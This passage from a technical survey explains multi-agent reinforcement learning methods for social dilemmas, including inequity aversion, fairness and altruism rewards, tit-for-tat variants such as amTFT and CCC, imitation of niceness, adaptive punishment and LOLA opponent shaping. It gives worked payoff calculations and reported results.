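The best weights that Hughes and colleagues found were 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt. A guilt weight this far below the threshold of 0.4 above can still be effective because a smoothed reward incurs a penalty at every step until it fades. If γλ were 0.95, for example, a single apple would add a total of 20 to the agent's smoothed rewards over all later steps. For an agent that stayed ahead of everyone, the guilt penalty for that apple would total 20 × 0.05 = 1, which equals the reward for eating it. A slightly larger weight could therefore make eating apples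 a net loss.

### Guilt in Clean Up, envy in Commons Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Clean Up and Commons Harvest with A3C, a policy-gradient algorithm. In both games, agents could fine one another with the penalty beam. Each episode of Clean Up began with so much waste that no agent could earn anything until one had cleaned. Agents trained only on their own rewards did badly in both games.

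Guilty agents solved Clean Up. In groups of five, two agents consistently removed large amounts of waste, and the group's return was high. Envy did not improve results there. In Commons Harvest, guilt helped a little, while envy helped a great deal, even when only one of the five agents had it.

The guilt and envy terms change the behaviour of different agents. Guilt reduces what an agent gains by getting ahead, and so changes its own behaviour. In Clean Up, a guilty agent soon learns by trial and error that it can reduce the penalty by cleaning, because this grows apples for others to eat. Envy gives an agent a reason to fine those that are ahead of it. With a weight of 5 and four co-players, each point of a co-player's lead lowers the agent's reward by 1.25 per step, and a fine sets that co-player back by 50. Agents that are fined learn to take fewer apples. Because one agent's envy improves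 the behaviour of others, it is closer to other-influence than its classification as an other-regarding preference suggests.

This also helps to explain why each term suits one game. Over-harvesting in Commons Harvest is a definite act that another agent can punish on the spot, whereas fining an idle agent in Clean Up does not make cleaning more attractive to it. Guilt gives an agent only a noisy signal of its own over-harvesting in Commons Harvest, because it depends on exactly where the apples are, which changes quickly.

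Hughes and colleagues add a simplified argument about learning. Suppose that in the short run every cooperator earns c and every defector earns more, d, regardless of the others. If x agents out of a large group of N cooperate, guilt lowers a defector's payoff to

$$d - \beta(d - c)\frac{x}{N}.$$

The penalty grows with the number of cooperators. If β is large enough, cooperating is better even in the short run once x/N exceeds 1/β. As in the two-player game, guilt sustains cooperation only if enough agents already cooperate. According to Hughes and colleagues, early training in Clean Up produces several cooperators, while in Commons Harvest agents learn to defect first.

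The timing of the penalties also matters. An agent that strips a patch of apples loses reward only much later, so it has trouble connecting the loss with what it did. The guilt penalty applies as soon as the agent gets ahead, and fines follow soon after. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Clean Up or the envy penalty in Commons Harvest, the benefit disappeared. The penalties therefore help partly by giving agents early feedback on their actions, as well as by changing what they are rewarded for.

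Three small games show the difference between the terms more clearly. Two agents sit in separate rooms with apples, and one of them has a button. In the first game, the button sends all of that agent's remaining apples to the other room. In the second, it creates extra apples for the other agent, which has fewer, without taking any from the agent that presses it. In the third, it destroys the apples of the other agent, which has more. Selfish agents never pressed the button. Guilty agents often pressed it in the first two games, even though they could only lose apples by doing so in the first. Envious agents pressed it in the third, although they gained nothing.

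With envy, the agents in Commons Harvest ate far more apples than before, but fines cancelled a large part of the gain. Each fine lowers the group's total reward by 51, the value of 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation grossly inefficient.

In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2018), one referee raised a different weakness of guilt, asking whether it is a bad idea for a designer who controls only some of the agents, since it makes them very exploitable. Hughes and colleagues concede that it does, and note that cooperation in Clean Up requires a group made up entirely of guilty agents. But mixed groups would also fail if guilty agents stopped cooperating because too few others did, as the analysis of the prisoner's dilemma predicts, so this evidence is ambiguous. The payoffs of each type of agent in mixed groups, which the referee also asked for, would help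 to settle the matter. Exploitation is plausible because an agent in a group compares itself with everyone, so it may well keep cleaning out of guilt towards other cleaners while a selfish agent eats.

### Agents with unequal opportunities

Inequity aversion treats a difference in reward as a sign that someone is taking too much. This assumption fails when agents that behave identically earn different rewards. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are years in prison. Player B serves five extra years for an earlier conviction, whatever either player does. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

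| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| A defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Without social preferences, each player gains 1 by defecting, as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. But B is behind A in every cell, so guilt never restrains it. Envy strengthens B's incentive to defect, because B is 5 behind under mutual cooperation and only 2 behind if it defects against a cooperator. Defecting would always widen A's lead by 3, so A cooperates whatever B does if its guilt weight exceeds 1/3. The preference that produced conditional cooperation in the symmetric game then leads one player to cooperate unconditionally and the other to exploit it.

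Demir and colleagues correct this by rescaling each agent's smoothed reward between its own lowest and highest values so far. In the example, both players' payoffs become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The players' rescaled payoffs are then equal under mutual cooperation, and a lone defector gets 1 more than its co-player. With a guilt weight above 1, each player's best reply is now to match its co-player's action. Demir and colleagues also let the designer give a stronger social term to agents whose actions have larger effects. Their agents don't need access to everyone's rewards, because they exchange estimates with the agents in view and pass on the most recent ones they have for everyone else.

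They tested the combination with independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns the value of its actions directly. In one version of the Coin Game, one agent earned a reward of 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5. When an agent took the other's coin, the coin's owner lost twice what it would have earned from it. Selfish agents took every coin and averaged a return of zero. Ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but mainly failed to restrain the agent with the higher reward. With the corrections, both agents learned to collect only their own colour, and did so sooner.

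In Commons Harvest, five agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. Here the beam removed its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low-paid agents fell so far behind that they stopped moving, and the others collected the remaining apples. Sustainability looked good among the high earners only because the low-paid agents had stopped harvesting. After the corrections, both kinds of agents harvested and used the beam less. The method also narrowed the gap between agents with ordinary and wide beams.

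The scale records the range of rewards that an agent has experienced, which may be narrower than the range it could reach. An agent that has only received low rewards can therefore appear well off when it reaches the top of that low range. The designer must also decide in advance which agents should get the larger weights.

### Combining altruism with fairness

Equality alone does not make a group productive, since agents that all earn nothing are perfectly equal. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* therefore combines concern for others' returns with a dislike of unequal ones. For two agents with positive returns, the utility is

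$$u = \bigl(s\,R_{\text{own}}^{\rho} + (1-s)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\bigr)^{1/\rho}.$$

The weight s sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ sets how much the agent values equality. At ρ = 1 the utility is a weighted sum of the returns, equivalent to a prosocial reward. As ρ falls, the smaller return counts for more.

Suppose that s = 0.3 and the agents have 10 to divide. At ρ = 1, the agent's utility is 7 if its co-player gets everything and 5 if they share equally, so it would rather give everything away. At ρ = 0.2, equal shares are still worth 5, but giving everything to the co-player is worth only about 1.7, and keeping everything is worth about 0.02. The agent still values its co-player's reward, but it now prefers sharing equally to leaving either of them with nothing.

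This utility also uses the returns that follow each step, whereas Hughes and colleagues compare what agents have earned up to that step. An agent that cleans a river can therefore get credit for apples that grow afterwards.

Pairs of agents played a harder version of Clean Up, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. An agent counted as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per 1,000-step episode. Under the new method, with s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, both agents were cleaners in nine of ten training runs, compared with two of ten under inequity aversion. In every run with selfish agents or agents that maximised the group's average reward, only one agent was a cleaner. The pair earned 0.31 per step under the new method, against 0.18 when maximising average reward, 0.14 under inequity aversion and 0.12 when selfish.

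Varying one parameter at a time showed that making agents less selfish increased the total amount of cleaning, although one agent again did most of it at the most altruistic settings. Lowering ρ divided both the apples and the cleaning more evenly but barely changed how much cleaning the pair did.

In Commons Harvest, the method earned 0.72 per step, while selfish agents earned 0.49 and inequity-averse agents 0.43. Altruism accounted for most of the improvement, since selfish agents already shared the apples evenly, much as they did in HarvestPatch. These figures come from one random seed. Both comparisons involved only two agents, whereas inequity aversion in the original study worked through a single punisher among five, so the results are weak evidence about larger groups. Inequity aversion, Hughes and colleagues' method, was the only competing method with a built-in concern for fairness.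 The paper appeared in 2026 but carries a 2022 conference reference.

### Estimating rewards instead of observing them

All these comparisons require some information about other agents' rewards, which separate designers may have no reason to share. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, each agent instead learns to predict its own reward from its current observation, its action and its next observation. It then applies the same model to a co-player's observations and actions, which it can see during training, to estimate what it would have earned in the co-player's place. These estimates replace the true rewards in Hughes and colleagues' formula.

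Inequity aversion works best when the agent also considers the co-player's future rewards. The agent applies its own value function, which estimates future return, to the co-player's current situation and adds the result to the co-player's smoothed reward. Without this estimate, a co-player that has just cleaned the river appears badly off even though apples are about to grow for it.

For purely prosocial agents, the researchers had more success when they used the estimates in the policy update. An agent then becomes more likely to repeat an action if its co-players did better than expected afterwards, according to the agent's own reward model and value function.

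They trained PPO agents with a full view of the map, choosing the settings on a few random seeds and testing them on eight others. The table gives average collective returns, with the return of the poorest agent in brackets.

| Objective | Clean Up, 5 agents | Commons Harvest, 7 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 248 (5) | 211 (28) |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 (96) | −1,935 (−771) |
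| Inequity aversion, estimates with look-ahead | 1,353 (252) | 271 (0) |
| Prosocial, true rewards | 1,530 (0) | 657 (1) |
| Prosocial, estimates in the policy update | 1,286 (83) | 416 (9) |
| Social value orientation, true rewards | 1,405 (5) | 744 (3) |

In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents did better with estimated rewards than with true ones, and each ate about a fifth of the apples. Prosocial agents with true rewards produced slightly more in total, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. The estimates probably account for little of the improvement in inequity aversion, because adding look-ahead roughly doubled the harvest and the agents using true rewards had no look-ahead. With a strong guilt weight, the agents using true rewards stopped eating, because a single apple seemed to put them far ahead of the agents that were cleaning. The tuning procedure therefore chose a weak guilt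 weight.

Agents that used true rewards still earned the highest collective returns in Commons Harvest. They earned 744 with social value orientation and 657 with prosocial reward, while the best agents that used estimates earned 416. Rewards were hardest to estimate in this game, where the reward model relied on image features learned for another purpose and the 50-point fines dominated what it learned. But with prosocial reward, one agent received about 560 of the 657, so true rewards raised production without helping the other agents much.

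Inequity aversion with true rewards failed badly in Commons Harvest. An average of −1,935 is possible only if agents fine one another heavily, which is the same mechanism that had sustained cooperation in this game for Hughes and colleagues. The 95% interval extends about 4,600 on either side, so results varied enormously between runs. The inequity-averse agents that used estimates avoided this failure largely because tuning had given them a weaker envy weight. The effect of punishment evidently depends on details such as group size and the weights, and the fines can exceed the rewards from the apples.

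The look-ahead is also fragile. When agents could see only a 15 × 15 window around themselves, as in the original experiments, inequity-averse agents with estimates and the look-ahead earned nothing in Clean Up unless they also had memory. The estimates were still accurate, but the value function was inaccurate for co-players in parts of the map that the agent could not see. Agents with true rewards also collected no apples when given the look-ahead, compared with 573 without it.

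In a last experiment in Clean Up, an apple was worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the others. An agent that estimates its co-players' rewards from its own cannot detect this difference, so it compares apples eaten instead of rewards earned. Under inequity aversion, the poorest agent still earned 224 when agents used these estimates, compared with 117 when they used true rewards. In both cases, the two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and so earned about twice as much.

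## Cooperating only with those who cooperate: conditional strategies and imitation

An inequity-averse agent may stop cooperating when its co-player defects, but only because cooperating would leave it further behind. The first other-influence algorithms that Du and colleagues list are conditional by design. They cooperate only with co-players that cooperate, so that even a selfish co-player earns more by cooperating.

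### Tit-for-tat and the value of future rewards

Tit-for-tat won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) lists the four properties that Axelrod thought explained its success. Tit-for-tat is nice, because it starts by cooperating, and clear, because a co-player can easily work out how to adapt to it. It is also provocable, because it retaliates against defection, and forgiving, because it cooperates again once the co-player does.

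Suppose that a selfish player facing tit-for-tat defects once and then returns to cooperation. In the round of the defection it earns 5 instead of 3. In the next round tit-for-tat copies the defection while the player cooperates, so the player earns 0 instead of 3. After that both cooperate again. The defection does not pay if

$$T - R \le \gamma (R - S), \quad\text{or}\quad \gamma \ge \frac{T-R}{R-S} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

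Permanent cooperation does at least as well as permanent defection from a lower discount factor, γ = (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2. Permanent defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a return of 5 + γ/(1 − γ), while permanent cooperation returns 3/(1 − γ). Between 1/2 and 2/3, the player does best by alternating. At γ = 0.6, for example, alternating returns about 7.8, always cooperating 7.5 and always defecting 6.5.

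A prosocial agent must put a weight w of at least 2/3 on its co-player's reward to cooperate with a cooperator. A selfish agent needs a discount factor γ of at least 2/3 to cooperate with tit-for-tat. The thresholds match because defecting against a cooperator reduces the co-player's reward by 3, and tit-for-tat imposes the same loss on the defector one round later. A selfish agent therefore faces the same choice as a prosocial agent with w = γ, but only as long as its co-player reciprocates.

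Tit-for-tat also has to respond quickly to deter defection. If it copied moves with a delay of k rounds, the condition would become γ<sup>k</sup> ≥ 2/3. At γ = 0.9, the delay could be at most three rounds.

### Switching between two policies

In the prisoner's dilemma, the co-player's move shows whether it has cooperated. In a sequential dilemma, a move is a step or a turn, which can be part of a cooperative or a defecting policy. In Commons Harvest, taking an apple does little harm when the patch is full but lasting harm when it is nearly empty. In Clean Up, an agent in the orchard may be free-riding or may have just returned from cleaning the river. A conditional cooperator therefore needs a way to detect cooperation as well as a policy for retaliating.

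Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, propose an algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). The designer first trains two policies by having agents play each other. In one set of training runs, each agent receives only its own reward and learns a selfish policy. In the other, each agent also receives its partner's reward (a prosocial reward with w = 1) and learns a cooperative policy.

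When it meets a new partner, the amTFT agent plays the cooperative policy and compares each of the partner's actions with what that policy would have done. If the two differ, the agent estimates how much the partner gains from the deviation, either with a learned Q function or by simulating how the game would continue. It adds this gain to a running debit, so a harmless deviation should add nothing. Once the debit passes a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for long enough to cancel the partner's gains, and then cooperates again.

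On the standard payoffs, a partner gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, both compared with mutual cooperation. At γ = 0.9, one round of punishment lowers the partner's discounted return by 1.8, slightly less than it gained by defecting. Two rounds lower it by about 3.4, which is more than the gain.

### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

The amTFT agent must see what its partner does and predict the consequences. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, avoid both requirements. Their agent, known as CCC, uses the same two kinds of policy but looks only at its own rewards. It cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold and plays selfishly while it is below. The threshold is

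$$(1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD},$$

where ρ<sub>CC</sub> is the agent's average reward when both players cooperate, ρ<sub>CD</sub> is its average reward when it cooperates with a defector, and α sets how lenient it is.

Fishery is a game designed for the CCC agent. Two players live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish appear on each side and mature as they swim across. A young fish is worth 1 to the player that catches it and a mature fish is worth 3, so cooperating means letting young fish pass to the other player. A CCC agent cannot see its partner catch young fish, but it can detect that too few mature ones arrive. In matches against fixed partners, CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

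Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees. If the partner always cooperates, both players get the average rewards of mutual cooperation. If the partner's behavior would keep the agent below its threshold, the partner earns no more than it would from mutual defection. The proof assumes that long-run average rewards do not depend on where the game starts. Commons Harvest violates this assumption within an episode, because a patch stripped of apples never recovers.

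The guarantees also allow a little exploitation. With the standard payoffs and α = 0.05, the threshold is 2.85. A partner that defects in just under 5% of rounds keeps the agent above it, and earns about 3.1 per round while the agent earns about 2.85.

To compare CCC with amTFT, Peysakhovich and Lerer used a version of Pong in which a player who scores a point gains 1 and the other player loses 2. Two cooperators just hit the ball back and forth. In a second, "risky" version, the loss is 20 but occurs only one time in ten, so the expected loss is still 2. The table gives the result for ordinary Pong first and risky Pong second.

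| Strategy | Return when paired with itself | Return against a defector, relative to defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 0 / −0.7 | −18.4 / −23.6 | −12.3 / −12.8 |
| Always selfish | −5.9 / −5.8 | 0 / 0 | −18.4 / −22.6 |
| CCC | 0 / −0.2 | −4.6 / −12.2 | 3.3 / −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 / −3.6 | −5.2 / −3.1 | 2.6 / 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, CCC did slightly better than amTFT on all three measures, although it needs much less computation. In risky Pong, a partner did better by defecting against CCC than by cooperating with it. A defector has a better than even chance of scoring six points before causing any loss, and the games lasted only 1,000 steps, so CCC often detected the defection too late. The amTFT agents still deterred defection, because they evaluated actions by their expected consequences. But when they played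 each other they lost 3.6, compared with 5.8 for selfish pairs, so they gained well under half of the benefit of cooperating. This was probably because noise in their estimates led them to punish partners that had not defected.

The same difference arises when people judge one another. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite an experiment in which one person divides money by choosing between a die that usually gives an even split and one that usually gives an unfair split. CCC would punish an unfair result even if the person had chosen the fair die, while amTFT would respond to the choice of die. The human subjects also relied heavily on the result.

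### Degrees of cooperation and inferred intentions

Both algorithms switch between full cooperation and full defection, although a partner may do something in between. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, therefore mix the two policies:

$$\pi_w = w\,\pi_{\text{cooperative}} + (1-w)\,\pi_{\text{selfish}}.$$

In this formula, w is the degree of cooperation. At w = 0.7, the agent's probability of taking each action is 0.7 times its probability under the cooperative policy plus 0.3 times its probability under the selfish one.

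Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate a partner's degree of cooperation from a sequence of game images. The training examples showed only full cooperation and full defection, but the network's output for mixed policies rose almost linearly with the true degree. The agent smooths these estimates over time and cooperates slightly more than its partner. This margin allows two agents that both start by defecting to raise their cooperation in response to each other until both cooperate fully. If they only matched each other, they would keep defecting.

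Wang and colleagues tested the method in two games. In Fruit Gathering, two agents collect apples and can temporarily remove each other with a beam. In Apple-Pear, each agent prefers one kind of fruit but gains something from taking the other's. Pairs that used the method reached full cooperation from all four combinations of cooperative and selfish starting policies. They took longer in Fruit Gathering, where the network had to rely mainly on how often an agent fired its beam.

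The margin has the same drawback as leniency in CCC. Suppose the degree of cooperation is the probability of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, and the agent adds 0.05 to its partner's. A partner that cooperates 95% of the time then receives full cooperation and averages a payoff of 3.1, while the agent averages 2.85, as in the example above.

Wang and colleagues' detector links patterns of behaviour to a degree of cooperation. In *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (2016), Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' agent instead infers what its co-players intend, decides whether to cooperate or compete with them, and then uses a planner suited to that decision. Du and colleagues list this algorithm as "hierarchical social agency". Separating the decision from the planning helps because the same intention can require different movements in different places. If two agents need to pass each other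 in a corridor, one can cooperate by stepping aside or by waiting, depending on where the other is.

### Imitating niceness

Eccles and colleagues train two kinds of agents together so that agents can learn reciprocity during play, without two policies prepared in advance. Innovators are ordinary selfish learners. Imitators also earn their own extrinsic reward, but they are penalized when their niceness differs from an innovator's.

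The niceness of an innovator's action is its effect on the imitator's expected return:

$$n(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

This resembles the advantage used in policy gradients, except that Q and V here predict the imitator's return from the innovator's situation and action. An agent's total niceness N is the sum over its past actions, with each action counting 5% less after every step. The imitator's intrinsic reward is

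$$-\,(N_{\text{imitator}} - N_{\text{innovator}})^2.$$

To evaluate its niceness, the imitator applies the same network to its own situation and actions, as if it were the innovator. This works only if the game is symmetric, so that an action affects both players in the same way. The network is also unreliable for actions that the innovator rarely takes, so Eccles and colleagues add a penalty that discourages the imitator from taking them. In a simpler variant, the programmer defines niceness, for example by counting how often an agent removes pollution in Clean Up.

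In the Coin Game, the network learned which actions were harmful. It assigned an average niceness of −0.35 to taking the other agent's coin, −0.004 to taking one's own and 0.007 to taking none. Taking the other agent's coin reduces that agent's reward by 2, but V already includes the losses expected from the innovator's usual behaviour. Niceness therefore measures an action against what the innovator normally does, so an innovator that always took the other agent's coins would not appear especially harmful when it took one more.

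Pairs of one innovator and one imitator earned more in the Coin Game than selfish pairs, and more of the coins went to the agent of the matching colour. They did not reach the almost perfect cooperation that Lerer and Peysakhovich reported for amTFT. Eccles and colleagues think amTFT gives a partner a clearer signal because it switches sharply between two very different policies.

In Clean Up and Commons Harvest, one innovator trained with four imitators. In Clean Up, the group earned far more than selfish groups. The innovator periodically went to clean the river, and several imitators followed. Using only the penalty for unusual actions did no better than selfish training, and using only niceness matching gave inconsistent results.

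In Commons Harvest, the measure was the fraction of the episode that had passed when agents ate each apple. Eating at an even rate would give an average of 0.5, but selfish agents averaged only 0.1 because they ate nearly everything at the start. Early in training, groups with imitators also depleted the apples, but they later learned to harvest more slowly and earned more.

To check that imitators were responding to the innovator, Eccles and colleagues trained a network to predict the agents' actions in Clean Up and measured how much each agent affected its predictions about the others. With a hand-made measure of niceness, the innovator's influence on imitators was 0.97, while imitators' influence on the innovator was 0.30. With a learned measure, the figures were 0.35 and 0.21. Selfish agents' influence on one another was 0.27, so the evidence of reciprocity is strong for the hand-made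 measure and modest for the learned one.

The innovators had not learned a lasting preference for cooperation. When Eccles and colleagues put copies of a trained innovator together in Clean Up without imitators and let them keep training, the copies soon became selfish and collective reward fell.

Imitation is an odd member of the other-influence group because the imitator's intrinsic reward does not depend on what the innovator will do later. It depends on how much each agent's actions help or harm the other, and it penalises differences in niceness much as inequity aversion penalises differences in reward. The innovator learns to cooperate because of the imitator, which is why the designer creates the imitator, but the imitator is not itself trying to achieve this. But the imitator does not value the innovator's welfare as a prosocial agent would either, because it loses reward for being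 too nice as well as for being too harmful.

### Mistakes and misjudged partners

Tit-for-tat performs badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting, which earns them an average of 2.5 each. Another mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. If every move has the same small chance of being a mistake, the pair eventually spends equal time in all four cells of the payoff table and averages 2.25, the same as two players choosing at random. If mistakes are rarer, the decline takes longer, but the long-run average is the same.

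Peysakhovich and Lerer write that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium, because the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. This claim is too strong if neither player makes mistakes. At γ = 0.9, tit-for-tat then earns 30 against itself, the same as an unconditional cooperator would earn against it. After an accidental defection, though, a player that retaliates gets about 26 and one that overlooks the defection gets 30, so retaliating is no longer in its interest.

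An agent can avoid long feuds by overlooking some defections, but this weakens deterrence. If it overlooks a share g of them, a single defection does not pay a selfish co-player as long as

$$\gamma(1-g) \ge \frac{2}{3}.$$

At γ = 0.9, the agent can leave at most about a quarter of defections unpunished, whether it forgives them or fails to detect them. Designers of detectors therefore have to balance false alarms, which start mutual retaliation, against missed defections, which encourage exploitation.

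If two CCC agents both fall below their thresholds in the prisoner's dilemma, both defect and earn 1 per round, which keeps them below their thresholds permanently. A partner can end a CCC agent's defection by giving it extra reward, but a CCC partner that is itself below its threshold will not do so. Peysakhovich and Lerer's guarantee of cooperation assumes a partner that always cooperates, so it does not cover this case. This deadlock evidently seldom arose in Pong, where pairs of CCC agents lost almost nothing.

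A partner that changes its behaviour is also hard to judge. When Wang and colleagues had the partner switch between cooperative and selfish policies, their agent earned more than an unconditional cooperator would have, and the pair earned more in total than if the agent had always been selfish. But the agent judged the partner less accurately when the partner switched quickly, because the partner might have changed again by the time the agent had adjusted.

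### Larger groups

Withholding cooperation in a group harms cooperators along with the defector, and one conditional cooperator may have too little effect to deter anyone from defecting. In a public goods game, for example, five players each decide whether to contribute 1, and the total is tripled and shared equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution, so it loses 0.4 by contributing. If the other four players copy the contribution in the next round, the contributor gains another 2.4, so contributing is worthwhile at any discount factor above 1/6. But if only one of the others is a conditional cooperator, and it matches the average contribution of the other four players, one player's contribution raises that agent's next contribution by only 0.25. The contributor then gains at most 0.15, which is less than the 0.4 it lost.

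Eccles and colleagues' groups of five resembled the favourable case because four agents imitated the fifth. Their results show that a selfish learner can become cooperative when everyone around it reciprocates, but they don't show that one imitator could have the same effect on four selfish learners.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, target individual defectors with fines instead. Each agent trains a network to identify which of a co-player's actions would most reduce the agent's own reward. It then gives up some reward to fine the co-player for such actions, with larger fines for more harmful ones, and punishes less often if defections do not decrease. In the public goods game above, they calculate that a player earns more by contributing than by defecting once the fine from each of the four other players exceeds 0.1. In their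 experiments, players cooperated fully with fines of 0.3 or more, regardless of how much reward punishers gave up within the range tested.

The detection network mattered most. In the Coin Game, the agents' total reward was 24.6 with the full method and 0.01 without the detection network. Removing the adaptive adjustment of punishment changed the full method's total by only about 0.01. Unlike tit-for-tat, which uses only the moves already available, the method adds fines to the game.

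### Learning to cooperate before cooperating conditionally

Most of these methods rely on a cooperative policy that the designer trains in advance on the players' combined reward. In amTFT and CCC, this policy is trained on the same prosocial reward that Du and colleagues class as an other-regarding preference. The finished agent follows the policy only while its partner cooperates, but the designer needs to know both players' rewards to train it. If prosocial training fails to discover cooperation, as it did in the grid version of the stag hunt, the agent has no cooperative policy to follow.

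Even when training succeeds, an agent may learn a form of cooperation its partner does not share. In Clean Up, a group does best when some agents clean and others eat apples. Two agents trained separately may both have learned to eat while the other cleans, and each will look like a defector to the other. Peysakhovich and Lerer rule out such cases by assuming that any player's cooperative policy works with any other's. They also note that maximising total reward is a natural definition of cooperation in symmetric games, but that people take inequality and social norms into account as well. An agent that has learned to maximise the total may therefore punish a partner for insisting on a fairer share.

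## Steering a co-player's next learning step: LOLA and its successors

Algorithms such as amTFT reciprocate because their designers build in the switch between a cooperative and a selfish policy. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) showed that selfish agents can learn to reciprocate without such a switch if each one accounts for how the other learns. The paper's algorithm, LOLA, started the line of work now called opponent shaping.

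### The learning rule

Let V<sup>1</sup>(θ<sup>1</sup>, θ<sup>2</sup>) be the agent's expected return, which depends on the parameters of both policies, and V<sup>2</sup> the co-player's. A naive learner follows ∇<sub>1</sub>V<sup>1</sup>, the gradient of its return with respect to its own parameters. A LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is about to take one naive learning step,

$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_2 V^2,$$

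and maximises the return it will get after that step, V<sup>1</sup>(θ<sup>1</sup>, θ<sup>2</sup> + Δθ<sup>2</sup>). The constant η, often called the look-ahead rate, is the learning rate that the agent attributes to its co-player. If the step is small, a first-order expansion around the current parameters shows that this return is approximately

$$V^1 + \eta\,(\nabla_2 V^2)^{\top}\,\nabla_2 V^1.$$

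The second part is the change in the agent's return that the co-player's step will cause. Both of its factors depend on θ<sup>1</sup>, so the gradient with respect to θ<sup>1</sup> has three terms:

$$\nabla_1 V^1 \;+\; \eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2 V^1)\,\nabla_2 V^2 \;+\; \eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2 V^2)\,\nabla_2 V^1.$$

The first term is the naive gradient. The second adapts the agent's policy to the co-player's anticipated learning step but treats that step as fixed. The third, the shaping term, accounts for the agent's influence on that step. Its factor ∇<sub>1</sub>∇<sub>2</sub>V<sup>2</sup> measures how the agent's parameters change the direction in which the co-player learns, and ∇<sub>2</sub>V<sup>1</sup> gives the direction in which changing the co-player's parameters would benefit the agent. Foerster and colleagues kept the first and third terms and dropped the second.

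The co-player's return, V<sup>2</sup>, appears in this rule only because it determines what the co-player will learn. The agent gains nothing from a high V<sup>2</sup> in itself, so LOLA is one of the clearest members of the other-influence group.

### Why the one-shot game does not reward influence

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each policy is just a probability of cooperating, p for the agent and q for its co-player. With the standard payoffs,

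$$V^2 = 1 - q + 4p - pq.$$

The co-player's gradient is −(1 + p), and the cross-derivative is

$$\frac{\partial^2 V^2}{\partial p\,\partial q} = R - S - T + P = 3 - 0 - 5 + 1 = -1.$$

The agent's return rises with q at the rate 4 − p, so the shaping term, −η(4 − p), is always negative and pushes the agent further from cooperation. At p = q = 1/2 and η = 0.1, the naive gradient is −1.5 and the shaping term adds −0.35.

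The reason is that the co-player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector. An agent that cooperates less often therefore slightly slows its co-player's drift towards defection. The cross-derivative is the co-player's fear, P − S, minus its greed, T − R. Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator. With these payoffs, greed and fear are equal, so the shaping term vanishes in the one-shot game.

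### Why reacting to the last move changes the result

Now suppose that the game repeats and the agent can react. It cooperates with probability a after its co-player has cooperated and with probability b after its co-player has defected. To keep the calculation short, let the co-player still cooperate with a fixed probability q in every round, and consider average payoffs over a long game. The agent then cooperates at an overall rate of c = b + (a − b)q, and the co-player's gradient becomes

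$$\frac{\partial V^2}{\partial q} = -(1 + c) + (4 - q)(a - b).$$

The first part is the old incentive to defect. The second is new: when the co-player cooperates more often, the agent does too, in proportion to the gap between a and b. The single cross-derivative of −1 now splits in two:

$$\frac{\partial^2 V^2}{\partial a\,\partial q} = 4 - 2q, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 V^2}{\partial b\,\partial q} = -(5 - 2q).$$

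The two quantities still add up to −1, so raising a and b together has the same effect as before, but the agent can now change a and b separately. The first quantity is positive and the second negative for every q, and the agent always gains when its co-player cooperates more. The shaping term therefore raises a and lowers b, which moves the agent towards tit-for-tat.

If a, b and q all start at 1/2, the naive gradient is −0.75 for both a and b. The shaping term adds 10.5η for a and −14η for b. With η above about 0.07, the agent learns to cooperate more after cooperation and less after defection. If the agent's overall rate of cooperation stays at 1/2, a naive co-player starts learning to cooperate once a exceeds b by more than 3/7.

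In the full game, the co-player can also react, and each policy has five probabilities. When both agents use LOLA, each gives the other a reason to cooperate.

### Results against itself and against naive learners

Foerster and colleagues ran the iterated prisoner's dilemma 50 times with a discount factor of 0.96. When the agents could calculate exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. When they had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17 and naive pairs again averaged −1.98. By the researchers' measure, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time with exact gradients and 66% with estimated ones. Naive learners scored about 20% on this measure while earning almost exactly the reward for mutual defection, so the measure can't be the share of runs that ended in cooperation.

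They also paired different learners, including a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its co-player uses ordinary LOLA.

| Pairing | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
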